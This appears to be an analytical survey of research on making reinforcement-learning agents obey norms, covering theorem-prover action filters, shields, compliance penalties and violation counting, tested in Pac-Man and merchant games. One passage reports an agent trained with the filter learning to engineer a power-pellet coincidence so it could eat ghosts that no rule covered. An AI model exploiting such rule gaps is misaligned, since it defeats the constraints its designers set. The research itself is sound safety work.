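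This scheme cannot handle some duties that can be met in more than one way. Suppose a driver must signal, and both the indicator and a hand signal count as signalling. A rule that derives a duty to use the indicator from the duty to signal needs a matching rule for the hand signal, so both become obligatory. Because the agent can perform only one action per step, the supervisor treats a duty to do one thing as a ban on everything else, so the duty to use either signal forbids the other. Neufeld later built a second version that uses a wider definition of violation, which avoids the problem but runs the prover more often.

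### One step of the game

Pac-Man moves through a maze of 20 by 11 cells and has to eat 97 food pellets while two ghosts, one blue and one orange, wander at random. He gains 10 points for each food pellet and 500 for finishing the maze, and loses 1 point for each step. If he collides with a ghost, he loses 500 points and the game ends. But after he eats one of two power pellets, the ghosts become "scared" for a while, and he can eat them for 200 points each.

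The main norm is that Pac-Man must not eat ghosts, which makes him "vegan". Neufeld and colleagues took the norm and the maze from a 2019 study by Noothigattu and colleagues. The maximum score is about 2,170, or 1,370 without eating ghosts.

Suppose Pac-Man is in column 2, row 3, and a scared ghost is two cells north, in row 5. One step of the loop then runs as follows.

1. The agent sends the supervisor the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, which ghosts are scared, and the moves that the walls allow.
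2. A translator turns this information into facts. It also writes the definitions that apply at these positions, such as a strict rule that a ghost in row 5 is within range of a move north from row 3.
3. The translator adds the norms. The vegan norm becomes a defeasible rule with no conditions: ⇒ O(not eat). Another rule says that if eating is forbidden, the ghost is scared and it is within range to the north, then moving north is forbidden.
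4. SPINdle, a theorem prover for this logic, derives O(not north).
5. The supervisor removes "north" and returns the other moves. If the Q-values were 240 for north, 150 for east and 130 for standing still, the agent would go east.

The ghost might have moved away, and then going north would have done no harm. But Pac-Man cannot predict the ghosts' moves, so Neufeld and colleagues deliberately treat any move that could end in eating a ghost as though it did.

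SPINdle's computing time grows linearly with the size of the theory. Rewriting the definitions at each step keeps the theory small, rarely above 50 rules. In the vegan tests on an ordinary laptop, the prover took 1.1 milliseconds on average and at most 97 milliseconds. However, Neufeld and colleagues warn that a query at every step may be too slow for agents that have to react very quickly or process a lot of data.

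### When every move breaks a norm

In a normative deadlock the filter would leave nothing to choose from, so the supervisor looks for the lesser evil. It takes each available action in turn, adds the fact that this action is obligatory, and runs the prover again. A fact defeats any defeasible rule that contradicts it, which means that the prover's log now lists the rules the action would break as "defeated". The supervisor computes

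score = rules applied − rules defeated

and returns the action with the highest score. If several tie, the agent chooses among them by Q-value. The model for this was a principle that the Indian philosopher Kumārila discussed in the seventh century, in connection with conflicting commands in the Vedas. It prefers the norm that conflicts with the fewest others.

The score works much like a plain violation count. It has no weights, so a designer who wants one norm to matter more has to list it twice. Neufeld did this by adding a second ban on eating the blue ghost. In 1,000 games, the agent then ate two blue ghosts and 34 orange ones. It ate both blue ghosts in a dead end where there was no orange ghost to eat instead.

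With the same trick, splitting a norm in two doubles its influence, so the wording of the rules matters a lot. Neufeld acknowledges there is no general proof that this fallback picks the action with the fewest violations.

The count handles contrary-to-duty obligations. Neufeld and colleagues added the norm that if Pac-Man eats a ghost, he must do so while standing still. They tested it on a position from an earlier game, with one scared ghost directly to the east and another just round a corner to the northwest. Under the vegan norm alone, the supervisor had rated all three available actions equally bad and returned them all. With the new norm, it returned only "stop", because moving east or west would break two norms.

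### Vegan and vegetarian games

The tests used two trained agents. The "safe" agent had learned to avoid all ghosts, because its training did not distinguish scared ghosts from dangerous ones. The "hungry" agent had learned to hunt scared ghosts for points. Each played with and without the filter, for 100 games in 2021 and 1,000 in 2022.

| Agent | Won, 2021 | Average score, 2021 | Ghosts eaten per game, 2021 | Won, 2022 | Average score, 2022 | Ghosts eaten per game, 2022 |
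|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, no filter | 88% | 1,189 | 0.05 | 90.5% | 1,208 | 0.067 |
| Safe, vegan | 89% | 1,193 | 0.03 | 91.4% | 1,217 | 0.020 |
| Hungry, no filter | 87% | 1,504 | 1.70 | 90.9% | 1,608 | 1.74 |
| Hungry, vegan | 92% | 1,212 | 0 | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.043 |

In the longer test, the filter cut the number of ghosts the hungry agent ate from about 1,740 to 43 and hardly changed how often it won. Its average score fell by 398 points, about 340 of them because it ate fewer ghosts. Longer games may explain much of the rest. At the rate measured in 2022, 100 games would include about four eaten ghosts, so the perfect result in 2021 may partly reflect luck or differences in the agent's training.

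The supervisor saves a report whenever it finds no compliant move, so the researchers could reconstruct the remaining violations. Nearly all occurred in corridors or corners with a scared ghost on either side of Pac-Man. In 2,000 games, one occurred in a dead end with a ghost at the only exit. Neufeld and colleagues prove that the vegan norm produces a deadlock only in these two kinds of position. If three or more directions are open, two ghosts cannot block them all.

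A third way of eating a ghost produced no report. In a "vegetarian" version, only the blue ghost was off limits, and the agent ate it once in the 100 games from 2021. Pac-Man and the ghost had entered a power pellet's cell at the same moment. The ghost was not yet scared when the supervisor checked the move, so no rule applied. The game then made the ghost scared before determining which of the two was eaten.

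Neufeld and colleagues then added a norm that keeps Pac-Man away from such spots when a ghost is near, and the agent committed no violations in the next 100 games. In the 1,000-game runs, the agent ate no blue ghosts with or without the extra norm, probably because it had trained for longer and played better.

In another experiment, the agent was allowed to eat any ghost once it had broken the vegan norm. In 1,000 games it broke the norm 55 times and ate 97 ghosts. Neufeld and colleagues suspect that the extra points drew the agent into positions where it could not avoid eating a ghost. This is plausible, but the agent ate 43 ghosts in the ordinary vegan test, and the difference between that and 55 violations is small enough to be chance.

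These results come from one game with very simple norms. According to the 2021 paper, Pac-Man offers few opportunities to test meaningful ethical rules.

### Shields

A shield also keeps an agent from taking unsafe actions, but a program computes it before the agent starts work. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017), the designer supplies a coarse model of how the environment can respond to the agent's actions and a safety requirement in linear temporal logic, for example that a valve, once open, stays open for at least three seconds.

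The program treats the two as a game in which the environment tries to force a breach. It computes the states from which the agent can stay safe whatever the environment does, and the shield allows only actions that keep the agent within those states. The shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions or replace an unsafe choice after the agent has made it.

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the advantage with a car heading for a cliff. The car has to brake long before the edge, so the shield must exclude every state from which the car can no longer stop in time. The supervisor would find no violation until the car was one step from the edge, when every action might send it over.

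A shield therefore offers a much stronger guarantee. The agent never breaks the requirement, even while learning, provided that the coarse model covers everything the real environment can do. But a shield can't guarantee this if the environment can force a breach. The cleaning robot in the previous section could not have a shield for "always, all rooms are clean", because a person can make a mess at any time.

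The supervisor needs only the agent's current observations and some basic facts about how the environment works. It still gives an answer in a deadlock, and a designer can change its norms while the agent is running. Researchers have since tried to make shields less demanding. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) covers environments whose inner workings are hidden, and *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) covers safety requirements with adjustable parameters.

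### A private road at the end of the route

Neufeld describes a self-driving car that plans a route without regard to local regulations and relies on the supervisor to enforce them. When the car reaches a private road, the supervisor removes the option of driving on, and the car has to turn round and find another way. A car that had taken the rule into account from the start could have chosen a better route. If the street leading to the private road is one-way, the car is in a normative deadlock. The supervisor can then pick the lesser violation, but a decision several streets earlier had already made some violation unavoidable.

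The agent learned its Q-values when every action was available. Once a filter removes some actions, those estimates are wrong, so the agent keeps heading for places it is not allowed to enter.

Neufeld and colleagues forbade Pac-Man to enter the cells with the power pellets. He does not need these pellets to win, and without them the ghosts never become scared, so the vegan norm is easy to keep. The hungry agent obeyed perfectly but won only 13.9% of its games. Ghosts could trap it in more places. It also kept trying to move through the forbidden cells, and when the filter removed that move, its second choice was sometimes to stand still, where it could stay until a ghost ate it. When the researchers closed off whole regions of the maze that also contained food, winning became impossible, and the agent lost all 1,000 games without breaking a norm.

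Enforcing even the plain vegan norm noticeably hurt the agent's performance in a smaller maze with a single ghost. According to Neufeld, the unfiltered agent won 68.5% of its games there, with an average score of 442. With the filter, it ate no ghosts but won only 46.6% of its games, with an average score of 25.

One remedy is to use the filter during training too, so that the agent learns to play with the moves it will actually have. In the small maze, this raised the win rate to 80.5%, but the agent also ate an average of 0.138 ghosts per game without triggering any violation reports. It had learned to cause the coincidence at the power pellet, which earned it 200 points and which no rule covered. Adding a norm against entering the pellet's cell ended the violations, and the win rate was 81.2%.

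The filter also had to stay on after training. The agent had never tried the forbidden moves, so their Q-values were still 0, their initial value. Without the filter, the agent chose a forbidden move whenever all the permitted moves had negative values.

In the full-size maze, training with the filter on barely reduced the number of ghosts the hungry agent ate. It ate 0.042 per game, compared with 0.043 when the filter was on only after training. During training it still earned 200 points for each ghost it could not avoid eating, so it had no incentive to stay out of the traps.

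## A Pac-Man agent that is penalised for breaking norms

In 2022, Neufeld used a method called norm-guided reinforcement learning to give the agent an incentive to avoid positions where it would be forced to eat a ghost. During training, a theorem prover checks each action the agent tries, and the agent receives a penalty if the prover can show that the action is forbidden. The agent learns to avoid these penalties, including ones several moves ahead, just as it learns to collect points.

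### The prover's verdict as a second reward

The supervisor builds the same kind of logical theory as it does for the filter. The filter has to work out the whole set of permitted actions, but a penalty requires only one conclusion, namely whether the chosen action a is forbidden. The penalty function is

Rₙ(s, a) = p if the prover derives O(not a) in state s, and 0 otherwise

where p is a negative number that the designer fixes in advance.

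The designer doesn't have to list the actions to penalise, because the prover finds them. Neufeld tested this with a norm that doesn't mention ghosts, a duty for Pac-Man to be benevolent. Under one definition, eating a person counts as not being benevolent, and under another, eating the blue ghost counts as eating a person. Further definitions, reused from the filter, make moving into a scared ghost's cell count as eating it. If the scared ghost is directly to the north, the prover uses these definitions to derive O(not north). The vegan norm produces the same ban, but with the benevolence norm a designer could broaden the idea of benevolence by adding a definition, without changing the penalty.

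### Compliance first, task second

Neufeld's "compliance MDP" is a Markov decision process with two reward functions, the task reward Rₓ and the penalty function Rₙ. Every policy has two values in each state, its expected discounted task reward Vₓ and its expected discounted penalty Vₙ. The agent should learn a policy that meets two conditions.

1. It is maximally compliant, which means that no policy has a higher Vₙ in any state.
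2. No other maximally compliant policy has a higher Vₓ in any state.

The definitions come from *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2021), which calls a policy "ethical" if it meets the first condition. Neufeld used the same word in 2022 but replaced it with "maximally compliant" in 2024. The newer term fits better because such a policy may still break norms. If every policy leads to at least one violation, the policy with the smallest expected penalty is still maximally compliant.

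### A weight that is large enough

Neufeld uses two methods to find this policy. The first is scalarisation, in which the agent learns both sets of Q-values and picks the action with the highest Qₓ + w · Qₙ. The designer has to choose a weight w that makes the agent put compliance first.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that such a weight exists. Any policy that is not maximally compliant has a lower violation value than one that is, so it scores lower once w is large enough. A finite decision process has only finitely many policies that assign one fixed action to each state, so a single w can be large enough to rule out all those that are not maximally compliant. The remaining policies have equal violation values, so the one with the best task value scores highest.

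In an illustrative game, a piece of garbage blocks an agent's path. The agent loses 1 point per step and gains 20 at its destination. Throwing the garbage at another agent carries a penalty of −10, and pushing it into a bin earns a bonus of 10 for praiseworthy conduct. The weight w applies to both. Which of three policies is optimal depends on w.

| Policy | Task value | Penalty value | Bonus value | Best when w is |
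|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the garbage at the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | below 0.24 |
| Get past without hitting anyone | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | between 0.24 and 0.7 |
| Push the garbage into the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

At w = 0.24, the first policy scores 4.67 − 2.4 = 2.27, the same as the second. At w = 0.7, the third also scores 0.59 + 1.68 = 2.27. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues therefore add a small margin and propose a weight of 0.71. In the resulting environment, an agent using ordinary Q-learning learned to take the garbage to the bin.

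Their agent has to avoid penalties and earn as much of the bonus as possible. These aims could conflict, so the proof assumes that some policy is best at both. This assumption holds automatically for Neufeld's agent, because it has only one penalty function and a finite process with discounting always has a policy that is best for a single function.

Finding the weight is harder than proving it exists. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues calculate it with a form of value iteration, which requires a model of the environment. Q-learning is attractive largely because it does not need a model. A designer without one can pick a very large weight, but has no proof that it is large enough. Neufeld refers to their algorithm but does not state which weight the Pac-Man agents used.

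### Lexicographic choice with a threshold of 0

Neufeld's other method, thresholded lexicographic Q-learning, needs no weight. With a threshold of 0 for violations, it strictly prioritises avoiding violations over the task. Neufeld proves that this yields a maximally compliant policy that does the task as well as any maximally compliant policy can.

The proof assumes that the Q-values are correct. With ordinary Q-learning updates, the task value of eating a power pellet would include the 200 points for then eating a scared ghost, which Pac-Man is not allowed to do. Neufeld does not discuss this problem in the short proof. Skalse and colleagues avoid it by changing the update rule.

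### Why the size of the penalty drops out

The designer still has to choose p. Neufeld proves that the choice has no effect on which policies are maximally compliant. Let dₜ be 1 if the agent takes a forbidden action at step t and 0 if it does not. A policy's violation value is then

Vₙ = E[p · d₀ + γ · p · d₁ + γ² · p · d₂ + …] = p · E[d₀ + γ · d₁ + γ² · d₂ + …]

where E stands for the expected value. The last factor is the expected number of forbidden actions, with later ones discounted, and it does not depend on p. Since p is negative, the policy with the highest Vₙ is always the one for which this number is smallest. A penalty of −1 and a penalty of −50 therefore pick out the same maximally compliant policies, and the same one among them is best at the task. Neufeld sets p to −1 from then on.

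The size of the penalty doesn't matter for lexicographic choice with exact values, but it does for scalarisation with a fixed weight. A scalarising agent maximises Vₓ + w · Vₙ, so multiplying the penalty by 50 has the same effect as multiplying the weight by 50. Suppose eating a ghost adds 200 to Pac-Man's task value and counts as one immediate violation. With w = 100 and a penalty of −1, he gains 200 and loses 100, so he eats the ghost. With a penalty of −3, he would lose 300, so he would leave it alone. Neufeld claims the method works regardless of the size of the penalty, but for scalarisation this is true only if the designer chooses the weight after fixing the penalty.

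The size of a penalty can also matter under lexicographic choice if the designer adds a tolerance for near-ties. With a tolerance of 0.1, for example, the agent would treat an immediate penalty of −0.05 as no penalty.

### Penalty and filter in the small maze

Neufeld first compared the methods in the small maze, a grid of 5 by 3 cells with 11 food pellets. A power pellet and a single ghost, which moves at random, start in opposite corners. Scoring is the same as in the full-size maze. Each agent trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000 test games.

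| Agent | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 68.5% | 441.71 | 0.851 |
| Filter only | 46.6% | 25.22 | 0 |
| Penalty only | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
| Penalty and filter | 86.3% | 448.23 | 0.001 |

Scalarisation and lexicographic choice produced identical results, so one row covers both. Neufeld concludes that they converged on the same policy.

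The penalty cut the number of ghosts eaten to a sixth, and the agent won far more often than with the filter alone. Neufeld attributes this to the agent being able to take the norms into account while learning its route. Adding the filter to the penalised agent almost eliminated the remaining violations. It ate only one ghost in those 1,000 games, again because Pac-Man and the ghost reached the power pellet at the same moment.

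Neufeld does not explain why the penalised agent won more games than the unconstrained one. One possible reason is that hunting the ghost and playing safe scored almost the same. The penalised agent ate 0.709 fewer ghosts per game, which lowered its average score by about 142 points. Its win rate was 13.5 percentage points higher, and since a win is worth 1,000 points more than a loss, this raised its average score by about 135. The unconstrained agent therefore had little reason to give up hunting, even though it lost more games that way.

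The 142 ghosts that the penalised agent ate are harder to explain. With the filter alone, the agent ate none in 1,000 games, so compliance was possible in this maze. An agent following a maximally compliant policy would have eaten almost none, and both methods should find such a policy if their Q-values are correct. The learned values must therefore have been wrong in some states.

Too little training is a likely cause, although Neufeld does not discuss it. Fifteen possible cells for Pac-Man, fifteen for the ghost and 2¹¹ combinations of remaining food give up to 460,800 situations, before counting whether the ghost is scared. The agent cannot have learned much about all of them in 9,000 games. If it has never tried a forbidden action in some state, that action still has its initial violation value of 0, so the agent treats it as fully compliant. This would also fit Neufeld's observation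 that the penalised agents broke the norm about as often as they lost, since an agent in an unfamiliar position is likely to make both kinds of mistake.

The table gives one result for each set-up and doesn't show how much the figures would vary if Neufeld trained the agents again. The large differences, such as 46.6% against 82.0%, are probably not due to luck in the test games. The difference in average score between the unconstrained agent and the agent with both methods is less than 7 points, which could easily be chance.

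### The larger maze

A table of Q-values for every state would be far too large for the full-size maze with two ghosts. Neufeld's agent therefore estimates each Q-value as a weighted sum of a few features:

Q(s, a) = θ₁ · f₁(s, a) + θ₂ · f₂(s, a) + …

A feature f might be the distance to an object or the number of ghosts within one step of Pac-Man. Training adjusts the weights θ, so an experience in one corridor also changes the estimates for similar corridors. The agent learns one set of weights for the task and another for the penalty. A second definition also counts eating the orange ghost as eating a person. The agents trained for 300 games and played 1,000.

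| Agent | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts eaten per game | Orange ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 90.8% | 1,545.91 | 0.823 | 0.846 |
| Filter only | 91.1% | 1,216.41 | 0.002 | 0.041 |
| Penalty only (scalarised) | 91.9% | 1,228.40 | 0.019 | 0.015 |
| Penalty (scalarised) and filter | 90.4% | 1,204.47 | 0 | 0.021 |

All four agents won about equally often. The penalised agent scored 318 points less than the unconstrained one, entirely because it ate fewer ghosts.

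In 1,000 games, the agents ate 43 ghosts with the filter alone, 34 with the penalty alone and 21 with both. Neufeld concludes that the penalty is more effective than the filter, presumably because the agent learns to avoid some positions where scared ghosts trap it from both sides. This is plausible, but a difference of nine ghosts in 1,000 games could be luck. There is stronger evidence that the two together work better than the filter alone.

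The filtered agents ate almost only orange ghosts, although the norms are the same for both ghosts. Neufeld does not comment on this. The agent with only the penalty shows no such imbalance, so the cause may be the filter's fallback for deadlocks, which counts rules. If the theory happened to contain one more rule against eating the blue ghost, the fallback would select the orange one whenever Pac-Man had to eat one of them. When Neufeld added such a rule on purpose in an earlier test, the outcome was very similar.

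Neufeld left the larger maze out of the version of the paper in the conference proceedings, which reports only the small one.

### The agent that stood still

All the penalised agents in the table for the larger maze use scalarisation. When Neufeld tried lexicographic choice in that maze with a threshold of 0, Pac-Man stayed at his starting position, where he could not violate a norm. Neufeld attributes this to the method giving compliance strict priority over the task.

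Strict priority alone does not explain it. Pac-Man could eat ordinary food without risking a violation as long as he avoided the power pellets. With exact Q-values, stepping towards the nearest food and standing still would both have a violation value of 0, so the task value would break the tie and he would go and eat.

Estimated values are rarely exactly equal. A weighted sum of features tends to apply what the agent has learned about risky places to harmless ones too, so the estimates for most moves were probably slightly below 0. When objectives are strictly ordered, even errors this small rule a move out, whereas they would hardly affect a scalarising agent with an ordinary weight.

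A threshold just below 0, or a tolerance for near-ties, might have got Pac-Man moving, but would also have allowed some actions with a small risk of a real violation. Neufeld does not report testing either.

### Permission to eat the blue ghost

Neufeld also tested whether the agents respond to a permission. In the small maze, a new norm allowed Pac-Man to eat the blue ghost, the only ghost there. The permission is a defeater, so the prover can no longer derive the ban on eating this ghost, and the agent receives no penalty for eating it.

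Both penalised agents then behaved exactly like the unconstrained one, winning 68.5% of games with an average score of 441.71 and 0.851 ghosts eaten per game. This is correct, because without penalties both methods are ordinary Q-learning. The designer had to add only one norm and could leave the duty of benevolence, the definitions and the penalty function unchanged.

In the larger maze, the permission covered the blue ghost but not the orange one. This time the penalised agent ignored it.

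| Agent | How the features treat nearby ghosts | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts eaten per game | Orange ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty only | Counted together | 91.7% | 1,226.41 | 0.018 | 0.017 |
| Filter only | Counted together | 89.1% | 1,351.20 | 0.831 | 0 |
| Penalty only | Blue and orange separate | 94.4% | 1,423.87 | 0.813 | 0.020 |

The prover judged each ghost correctly, but the agent could not learn the difference because one of its features counted the ghosts within one step regardless of colour. A move towards the blue ghost therefore looked the same as a move towards the orange one, and the penalties for eating orange ghosts made the agent avoid both. When Neufeld replaced this feature with one for each colour, the agent ate blue ghosts freely and mostly left the orange ones alone.

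The filter worked with the original features because the prover receives the positions of the two ghosts separately. The filter prevented every violation. Pac-Man was allowed to eat the blue ghost, so he probably always had a lawful way out when the two ghosts trapped him. The penalised agent with the better features still ate 20 orange ghosts in 1,000 games, and Neufeld regards these violations as unnecessary.

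A designer who changes the norms may therefore have to change the features too. Neufeld warns that choosing the features requires comparing the norms by hand with what is known about the environment, which could be unworkable in complex cases. The agent also needs retraining, whereas the filter can apply a new norm at the next step.

Neufeld recommends using the two methods together. The penalty teaches the agent to plan around the norms, while the filter stops avoidable violations and records the rest. But running the prover at every step after training may take too much computation for some applications, as Neufeld acknowledged in 2024. Without the filter, though, it is hard to find out why an agent broke a norm, because its Q-values indicate how many violations to expect after an action but not which norms the agent would break.

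### Two gaps that Neufeld admits

The first gap concerns norms that a stronger norm overrides. For example, a driver may have to speed to get a dying child to hospital. If the duty to hurry outranks the speed limit, the prover derives only the duty to hurry, so speeding is compliant and carries no penalty. Neufeld considers this right when the conflict is beyond the agent's control.

Giving the agent no penalty seems wrong when it caused the conflict. Suppose a courier accepts two urgent deliveries for the same hour, and a rule gives priority to the medical one. The courier delivers the medicine, misses the other delivery and receives no penalty, so a learning agent in this position would have no incentive to stop double-booking. Neufeld suggests that every available action should perhaps carry a penalty in such cases, with a smaller one for the better choice. The 2022 method cannot distinguish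 conflicts the agent caused from those it didn't, and Neufeld leaves this to future research.

The second gap is that all forbidden actions carry the same penalty. This matters most for contrary-to-duty obligations. Suppose an agent must do *a*, and must do *b* if it does not do *a*. In a state where *a* is impossible, the agent has to choose between *b* and a third action, *c*. It ought to choose *b*, but the penalty function gives it no incentive to.

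- The theory describes the state before the agent acts, so it does not contain the fact that the agent fails to do a. The duty to do b never comes into force.
- If the designer adds that fact, the duty to do a still counts as a ban on every other action, including b and c. The rules behind this ban are strict and defeat the weaker rule that requires b.

Both actions therefore receive the same penalty. If they also lead to equal penalties later, the agent chooses between them by task reward alone. The same happens in any deadlock where one action breaks one norm and another breaks five.

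Neufeld suggested grading the penalties by how much of the normative system an action violates. In 2024, Neufeld pointed out that this would bring back the problem of choosing the right penalty sizes, and counted violations instead. A later method, described in AIhub's *IJCAI2025 distinguished paper combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (2025), makes each norm a separate objective.

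## A merchant agent that counts its violations

In the Pac-Man tests, an action that breaks five norms carries the same penalty as an action that breaks one. Neufeld proposed a remedy called violation counting in the 2023 thesis. The 2024 paper on theorem proving develops the idea and tests it on a merchant who must carry goods past bandits.

### The merchant game

The game comes from *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* by Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni (2022). A merchant crosses a forest, divided into cells, to reach a market on the far side. Some cells contain trees or rocks, and the merchant can extract wood or ore from them and then pick it up. It earns a reward each time it extracts an item, picks one up or brings one to market. Every move must take it closer to the market.

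Bandits attack in the dangerous cells. The merchant can end the attack by fighting, or by unloading and losing all its goods. It can also try to flee, but this usually fails and the attack continues. The standard map has two dangerous areas. The merchant has to pass through one but can go around the other, although going through is more profitable.

Neufeld calls the merchant's normative system "pacifist". It consists of two norms and a definition:

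```
r1:                       ⇒  O(not in_danger)
r2:  in_danger, attacked  ⇒  O(negotiate)
r3:  attacked, unload     →  negotiate
```

The merchant must stay out of dangerous areas. If bandits attack it in one, it must negotiate, and unloading counts as negotiating.

Rule r2 is a contrary-to-duty obligation, and the thesis distinguishes two readings of such rules. On the first, negotiating makes up for being in the area, so the merchant may enter any number of times if it negotiates each time. On the second, stricter reading, the merchant should stay out wherever it can, and negotiating only keeps a bad situation from getting worse. Neufeld trains the merchant on the stricter reading, so the correct behaviour is to unload in the unavoidable area and go round the other one.

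### When an obligation counts as violated

The earlier methods test whether the prover can derive a ban on the specific action the agent takes. This test misses two kinds of norm.

One kind of rule concerns the agent's situation rather than its action. Rule r1 specifies where the merchant must not be, but it does not imply a ban on fighting or unloading.

The other kind is a duty the agent can fulfil in more than one way, such as a driver's duty to signal with the indicator or by hand. In Neufeld's example, singing also counts as negotiating, and under the old test a duty to sing and a duty to unload would forbid each other. Dropping the rule that allows only one action at a time does not help, because the ban on fighting also depends on that rule.

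The 2024 paper replaces the test with a definition of violation. For a state s and an action a, the logical theory now contains the labels that are true in s, the negation of every other label, the statement that the agent performs a, and the norms. The set of violations is then

violations(s, a) = { not p : the prover derives O(p) but cannot derive p }

A violation occurs when the prover can prove that an obligation holds but cannot prove that it has been fulfilled. If the merchant sings or unloads, the prover derives "negotiate" from the definition of that action, so the duty is fulfilled. The designer can write both definitions as they stand, without turning them into bans.

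The condition "cannot derive p" is weaker than "can derive not p". When the merchant fights, the theory proves neither that it is negotiating nor that it is not, so a definition that required proof of the breach would miss this violation.

Putting the burden of proof on the agent has a drawback that Neufeld does not discuss. Suppose the agent must not violate patients' privacy, opening file X is defined as a violation of privacy, and the agent opens a harmless file Y. The prover derives O(not violate privacy), but no rule allows it to derive "not violate privacy", so the harmless act is technically a violation. A designer can fix this by adding a defeasible rule that presumes innocence, "⇒ not violate privacy", which the strict definition for file X overrides. The merchant's norms do not need this fix because being in danger is one of the game's labels, so "not in_danger" is already among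 the facts whenever the merchant is safe.

### Counting by hand

Suppose the merchant is in a dangerous area and bandits are attacking. Rule r1 yields O(not in_danger), and r2 yields O(negotiate). The next step is to check which of these duties each action fulfils.

| Action | Stay out of danger | Negotiate | Violations | Yes-or-no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fight | Violated | Violated | 2 | −1 |
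| Try to flee | Violated | Violated | 2 | −1 |
| Unload | Violated | Fulfilled | 1 | −1 |

Every action violates r1 because the merchant is already in the area, so it is in a normative deadlock. The count distinguishes fighting from unloading, but the yes-or-no penalty does not.

The algorithm that produces the count is short.

1. Build the theory for the state and the action.
2. Run the theorem prover SPINdle once.
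3. Go through every basic statement in the theory and its negation. For each one that is obligatory but that the prover cannot prove, add 1.
4. Return the total.

The same result determines the penalty, which is −1 if the total is above 0 and 0 otherwise. The agent therefore gets the count without extra calls to the prover.

### The count as a tie-breaker

With violation counting, the agent's first objective is still the yes-or-no penalty. It learns a violation value Qₙ from that penalty and a task value Qₓ from the rewards of the game. In each state it chooses an action as follows.

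1. It keeps the actions with the highest Qₙ.
2. Among these, it keeps the actions with the fewest violations at this step.
3. Among these, it keeps the actions with the highest Qₓ.
4. If several remain, it picks one at random.

Suppose γ = 0.9 and the merchant leaves the area one step after the attack ends and meets no further danger. Whether it fights or unloads, it spends two steps in danger, so both actions have a Qₙ of −1 − 0.9 = −1.9. A failed attempt to flee adds a third step and lowers the value to −2.71, so the agent rules out fleeing. Fighting and unloading tie, and the agent uses the count to choose unloading. Without the count, the merchant would fight to keep its goods.

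The violation count cannot be the first objective because it covers only the present step, and an action that breaks no norm now may lead to several violations later. Under the rules as written, for example, a move towards a dangerous cell breaks no norm until the merchant is inside it. An agent that compared actions by the count first would rate a road into danger the same as a road around it, and would choose between them on other grounds.

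### Non-compliant steps and violations

The paper uses two different counts, which are easy to confuse. The "expected non-compliance count" of a policy covers a whole run:

ENCC = E[c₀ + γ · c₁ + γ² · c₂ + …]

Here cₜ is 1 if step t contains at least one violation and 0 otherwise. Neufeld proves that the policy above minimizes this number, which follows from putting Qₙ first. The violation count, by contrast, is the number of violations in a single step.

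In the conclusion, Neufeld describes the result as minimising the expected total number of violations. The proof shows something weaker, because ENCC counts the steps that contain a violation, regardless of how many norms each step breaks. Suppose one route has a single step that breaks five norms, and another has two steps that break one norm each. The agent takes the route with five violations, unless the second step of the other route is so far in the future that discounting reduces its weight to almost zero.

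Using the count only to break ties has similar effects:

- Suppose two roads each lead to one unavoidable non-compliant step, equally far ahead. On the left road the best available action breaks three norms, and on the right road it breaks one. The violation values are equal, and at the fork itself neither move breaks anything. The agent chooses by task reward and may well go left.
- Suppose negotiating took two turns and fighting took one. Fighting would then mean fewer non-compliant steps, so the merchant would fight, and the contrary-to-duty obligation would have no effect.

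The method also needs exact ties between violation values. Neufeld's thesis uses a version of the game without randomness, so the values of fighting and unloading can converge to the same number. In a game with chance events, learned values seldom tie exactly, and the count would rarely matter unless the designer treated nearly equal values as ties.

An alternative is to make the penalty itself equal to the number of violations. This would minimise the discounted total and solve the problem of the two roads. But the sizes of penalties would matter again, and Neufeld adds that their effect on an agent's behaviour is hard to predict in a complex environment. The tie-breaker doesn't entirely avoid the question of how much each violation should count, because adding them up assumes that they are all equally bad.

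### The merchant's routes

Neufeld trained merchants with and without the count and compared their paths.

| Agent | Dangerous areas on the map | In the unavoidable area | At the avoidable area |
|---|---|---|---|
| No norms | 2 | Fights | Enters |
| Yes-or-no penalty | 2 | Fights | Goes round |
| Penalty and count | 2 | Unloads | Goes round |
| Penalty and count | 4 | Unloads | Enters by choice |

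On the map with two areas, the penalised merchant takes the right path but fights the bandits. The merchant that counts violations takes the same path and unloads instead of fighting. The comparison is a fair test of the count because Neufeld used the new definition of violation for both agents.

The other map has four dangerous areas. After the unavoidable area, the merchant can either enter a second one and meet no more danger, or go around it and have to cross two more. It enters the second area, and it unloads whenever bandits attack.

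Neufeld presents this as a demonstration of the whole method, but the choice of route probably doesn't depend on the count. Neither move at the fork breaks a norm, so the agent chooses by the violation value alone. An agent with only the yes-or-no penalty should take the same route and fight along the way, although Neufeld does not report testing one. An action filter that blocks every move into danger would send the merchant around the second area and into the two others.

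The choice also depends on the discount factor, which the paper does not give for this game. Suppose that going round replaces one non-compliant step with two, both n steps later. The agent prefers the single earlier one only if 2 · γⁿ is greater than 1. With γ = 0.9 this is true for delays of up to six steps, and with γ = 0.99 for delays of up to 68. For longer delays, the agent goes round and breaks the norm twice. Whether an agent may break a norm now to break it less often later is a separate, ethical question.

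The evidence consists of one path for each agent, on small maps with two norms. Because the game has no randomness, a single run shows what a trained agent does, but not how reliably training produces that behavior. The experiment is best read as a worked example of the algorithm in a case that Neufeld designed to show the difference.

### The normative filter

Running a theorem prover at every step of training is slow, and most queries are repeats. The prover's answer depends only on the action and the labels that the norms mention, so an action always gets the same count in states where these labels match. Neufeld therefore computes all the answers before training.

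1. List the labels that occur in the norms.
2. For every combination of these labels being true or false, and for every action, build the theory and count the violations.
3. Store each result in a table.

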